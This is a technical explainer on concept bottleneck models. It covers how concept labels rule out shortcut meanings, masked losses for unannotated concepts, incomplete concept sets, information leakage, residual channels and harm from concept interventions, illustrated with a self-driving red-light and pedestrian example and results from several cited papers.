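The labels cut the 27 candidate meanings to 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The red-light output is now correct everywhere, but the pedestrian output is certain to be correct only when no light is red. If the car has to stop and no light is red, a pedestrian must be the reason. When a light is red, the car stops with or without a pedestrian, so the extractor can output either value for the pedestrian.

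Labels on some concepts settle the others in a scene if only one concept vector has both the labelled values and the right answer. Addition meets this condition, because the sum and the first digit determine the second digit. An unrestricted extractor that learns to add two digits therefore needs 98 labels on first digits, instead of 196 on both. Multiplication meets it only when the first digit isn't 0. If the first digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the second digit is, which leaves ten choices of second digit for each of the ten pairs that start with 0, or 10¹⁰ candidates. For the parity of three bits, labelling one bit in every scene reduces 65,536 candidates to 256, and labelling two leaves only the intended meaning (own arithmetic).

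A developer can use the same condition to choose labels. In the driving task, the label "no pedestrian" settles the scene (1, 0), because the car must then be stopping for a red light. "No red light" settles (0, 1) in the same way. Only (1, 1) needs both labels. These four labels leave a single candidate, whereas labelling the red light in all four scenes also takes four labels but leaves four candidates (own arithmetic). If there were more possible reasons to stop, annotators would have to rule out all but one before the rule implied the remaining one.

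If each output responds to only one hazard but the order is unknown, the developer can settle the order with less than the full label used earlier on a single-hazard scene. Marking the red light as present in the scene (1, 0) is enough.

### Unlabelled does not mean absent

Software often stores concept labels as a list of zeros and ones, so it is easy to fill the gaps with zeros. This trains the model to treat every unlabelled concept as absent. Suppose annotators skipped the pedestrian label in 60% of the images that show a pedestrian. Only 40% of those images are then labelled "present", so a model trained with cross-entropy learns to give pedestrians a probability of about 0.4, which rounds to "absent" (own example).

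*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) avoids this by labelling each concept in each image 1 if present, 0 if absent and −1 if not annotated. Each concept has about 1,000 annotated images, including both present and absent cases, and some images have no annotations at all. The paper uses a masked loss, which covers only the annotated pairs of image and concept.

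In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), an object detector called OWLv2 labels ImageNet photographs using a larger vocabulary of 4,751 concepts, but it checks each photograph only for concepts associated with its class. The original training procedure treated all the other concepts as absent. With a masked loss, which skips the unchecked concepts for each image, an average of 106 more of them per image scored above 0.5.

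Many of those high scores were probably right. People checked 453 image-concept pairs and judged that 72.9% of the sampled high-scoring concepts outside the detector's list were visible in the image, compared with 90.7% of the labels the detector had assigned as present. The 72.9% covers only high-scoring concepts, so it doesn't apply to unchecked concepts in general, most of which may well be absent. But it shows that filling the gaps with zeros would have trained the model on many wrong labels.

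### Combinations that no label covers

Suppose annotators label both concepts in every image, but each image shows either a clear road or both a red light and a pedestrian. Their labels require α(0, 0) = (0, 0) and α(1, 1) = (1, 1). The correct and swapped extractors both satisfy these constraints, and any number of further labels of this kind would fail to distinguish them. The labelled data here contains no scenes with a single hazard, whereas earlier such scenes were rare and random labelling was slow to find them.

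How many candidates remain depends on the extractor and on whether the training data also includes single-hazard scenes that have only a task label (own arithmetic).

| Extractor | Single-hazard scenes have task labels | Single-hazard scenes never occur |
|---|---|---|
| Any map | 9 | 16 |
| One hazard per output, order unknown | 2 | 2 |
| One hazard per output, order known | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the restricted extractor again generalizes from its labels to the missing combinations. The developer has to impose the restriction, for instance by giving one output only the part of the image with the traffic light and the other only the part with the road, because training on whole images doesn't push a network to separate two things that always appear together.

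Without such a restriction, the developer needs other examples, such as task labels from the ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency but must stop for a pedestrian. If single-hazard scenes have task labels from both the car and the ambulance, only two of the nine candidates for the unrestricted extractor remain. The extractor must be correct when there is only a red light. When there is only a pedestrian, it may still report a red light as well, since both vehicles stop for a pedestrian whether or not the light is red (own arithmetic).

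Another option is to change only one concept in a scene. A developer could take a labelled image with both hazards and erase the pedestrian. The edited image's true vector is (1, 0), so the developer gets a labelled example of a missing combination without another annotator. Changing the light to green in the original image produces (0, 1), and together the two edits rule out every meaning except the intended one.

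The developer has to know which concept changed. Suppose a video shows one hazard disappearing, and training requires exactly one output to change but doesn't specify which. Applying this requirement to both hazards cuts the 16 candidates to four, which still include the swapped extractor (own arithmetic). In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest learning from multiple views of a scene when developers can't build the separation into the network, but caution that formal guarantees may not hold. A network trained on edited images may also learn to detect traces of the editing instead of the missing pedestrian. Erasing irrelevant objects, such as litter bins, from other images would make those traces less informative (own suggestion).

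If the model also learns its own rule, that rule can still be wrong on the missing combinations. In Bortolotti and colleagues' test with missing digit pairs, the rules learned by models with full concept labels had an F1 score of 0.88 on familiar pairs but only 0.31 on new ones. Adding rule labels raised these scores to 0.95 and 0.69, though the score on new pairs varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.27.

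### A concept missing from the list

A concept set is complete if the true concept values determine the answer. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call a set incomplete when

H(Y | C) > 0,

where H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty about the answer Y that remains once all the listed concepts C are known.

Suppose the driving model's only concept is "red light", and all four scenes are equally common. If the light is red, the car must stop. If it isn't, the car must stop in half of the scenes, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. H(Y | C) is therefore half a bit, and a model that uses only the true red-light value can be right at most 75% of the time (own arithmetic).

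This definition also counts random mistakes in the task labels as incompleteness, because they make the answer uncertain even when no concept is missing (own observation). *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a condition that excludes such mistakes, namely that the image improves the prediction of the answer even after the concepts are known. When this condition holds, the model can gain accuracy by leaking information from the image into its concept scores.

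The gain from a leak can be large even when developers weight concept labels heavily. Suppose the red-light score is 0.02 for a pedestrian without a red light and 0.01 for a clear road. Both scores are nearly correct, since neither scene has a red light, but an inference layer can stop the car whenever the score exceeds 0.015. The average concept loss over the two scenes is only about 0.005 higher than if both scored 0.01, while the average loss on the answers falls from 0.69 to nearly zero. The leak would still reduce the total loss if concept errors counted a hundred times as much as wrong answers, and the two scores could be even closer together (own example).

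This example helps explain why Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept supervision is not always enough to prevent leakage when the concept set is incomplete. More red-light labels can push the scores closer to zero, but the model still has no other way to encode the pedestrian. Rounding the scores would stop this leak but limit accuracy to 75%. The developer can avoid both problems by adding "pedestrian" to the list and collecting labels for it.

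### What an unlabelled channel can carry

If the missing concept is unknown or too expensive to label, developers can add unlabeled outputs to the model, often called a residual channel. The inference layer then uses both the named concepts and these outputs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* describes residual channels as a pragmatic response to incomplete annotations, since accuracy can fall substantially without these channels.

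Marconato and colleagues (2023) report BDD-OIA results for a model of this type, Sawada and Nakamura's CBM-AUC. Its F1 scores were 70.8 on actions and 62.1 on concepts, compared with 68.2 and 60.5 for DeepProbLog with concept labels. The unlabelled concepts may account for CBM-AUC's higher action score. But CBM-AUC also learns its inference layer, while DeepProbLog uses fixed traffic rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unlabelled concepts.

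A residual channel makes it harder to correct the model. Suppose a model has a red-light output that is right on all the training scenes and a single yes/no output, z, that has no labels. The model learns its own rule. If we treat meanings that differ only by swapping 0 and 1 as the same, z can have four meanings that allow perfect answers. The table shows what happens when the extractor reports a red light that isn't there and a supervisor corrects it, assuming that z reflects the same mistake and doesn't change during the correction (own example).

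| What z detects | After correction, pedestrian present | After correction, clear road |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | stop (right) | go (right) |
| A pedestrian but no red light | go (wrong) | go (right) |
| Exactly one hazard | go (wrong) | stop (wrong) |
| Any hazard | stop (right) | stop (wrong) |

In the second row, the extractor detects a pedestrian and a red light that isn't there, so z is 0. The car stops because of the red light. Once the supervisor removes it, both outputs are 0 and the car drives at the pedestrian. In the last row, z already contains the answer, so correcting the red light has no effect. Parisini and colleagues warn about this last case, in which the model relies so much on the unlabelled channel that it behaves like an ordinary network without concept labels.

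Verghese and colleagues define intervention harm as an increase in the average loss on the answers after a concept is corrected. An earlier paper, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proposed two conditions for avoiding such harm: the residual channel should contain the task information that the concepts lack, and information about each named concept should stay in that concept's own output. Verghese and colleagues construct examples in which the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly, yet corrections increase the loss by an arbitrarily large amount. These examples don't show that such harm is common.

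One experiment tested how often correcting concepts does harm. Models were trained on 80 different sets of 50 concepts, drawn from the 312 in the CUB bird photographs, and the concepts were then corrected one at a time in 512 random orders. Corrections tended to do more harm when the set was less complete. Without any special training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198.

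Verghese and colleagues tested two additions to the training loss. An endpoint term penalises wrong answers after all the listed concepts have been corrected. With this term, correcting every concept reduced the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of correction orders still raised the loss at some point above its level before any correction. A monotonic term corrects a random subset of the concepts, then one more, and penalises any increase in loss from that last correction. Adding it reduced that share to 51.4% and the average size of the largest increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

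An order counts as harmful even if it increases the loss only slightly, so the 51.4% makes the problem look worse than it is. But these losses are averages over many images, and a small average increase could hide large increases on a few of them. Both terms require the true values of the listed concepts during training, so a developer with only a few concept labels can't apply them to the whole dataset (own observations).

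Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead update the residual channel whenever someone corrects a concept. Their model treats the scores behind the concepts and the residual outputs as jointly normal variables, and learns how they vary together. With one concept and one residual output, a correction that changes the concept's score by Δ changes the expected residual score by

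(covariance of the two scores / variance of the concept's score) × Δ.

If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, lowering the red-light score by 4 lowers the residual score by 2 (own example). The model computes the covariance separately for each image, so the same correction can raise the residual score in one scene and lower it in another. The "exactly one hazard" channel in the table would need corrections to work in both directions, because removing a wrongly detected red light should switch z on if there is a pedestrian and off if the road is clear (own observation).

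Marcou and colleagues tested the model on incomplete concept sets by reducing CUB from 112 concepts to 22 and the animal dataset AwA2 from 85 to 9. They report that it predicts better than competing concept-based models and that corrections remain effective. The residual outputs still have no names, so a person can't check what they mean.

### Checks before buying more labels

A developer should first check whether the concept list is complete, because more labels for the existing concepts can't make up for a missing one. If some labelled examples share a concept vector but have different answers, either a concept is missing or some labels are wrong. A model that uses only the listed concepts gives the same answer to every example with the same vector, so the best it can do is give the most common answer and get the other examples wrong. With the red light as the only concept, these unavoidable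 errors make up 25% of the driving data (own arithmetic).

Few vectors repeat when the list is long, so this count can miss conflicts. The developer can then train a flexible model on the true concepts and compare it, on held-out examples, with a model trained on the images. A simple linear layer isn't enough for this test. Parisini and colleagues note that an incomplete concept set and an inference layer that can't represent the true rule both lower accuracy and increase leakage.

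Copying labels from a class to all its images can make an incomplete list of concepts look complete. Marcou and colleagues treat the 112 CUB concepts as complete because they predict the species perfectly. But every bird of a species has the same copied labels, so any list that gives each species a different label vector would also predict the species perfectly, even if the concepts visible in a particular photograph couldn't identify the bird (own observation).

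To find missing combinations, the developer can count how many labelled examples show both concepts of a pair, only the first, only the second, or neither. For the 21 concepts in BDD-OIA, this means 840 counts for 210 pairs (own arithmetic). If two concepts only appear together, the money is better spent on new or edited scenes than on more labels for the existing ones. The counts should leave out missing labels, which would otherwise be mistaken for absent concepts.

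The developer can also estimate the value of a set of labels before buying it. The program countrss counts shortcuts given the available annotations, so the developer can compare its counts with and without the proposed labels. Marconato and colleagues caution in their overview that countrss assumes an extractor that processes concepts separately. For an unrestricted extractor, the true number of shortcuts could be much higher.

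Some remaining shortcuts don't justify more labels. Marconato and colleagues give the example of different types of obstacle on the road, which a car may not need to tell apart. If the car has to stop for all of them, and nobody plans to use the concepts for explanations or another task, the developer can leave the types unlabelled.
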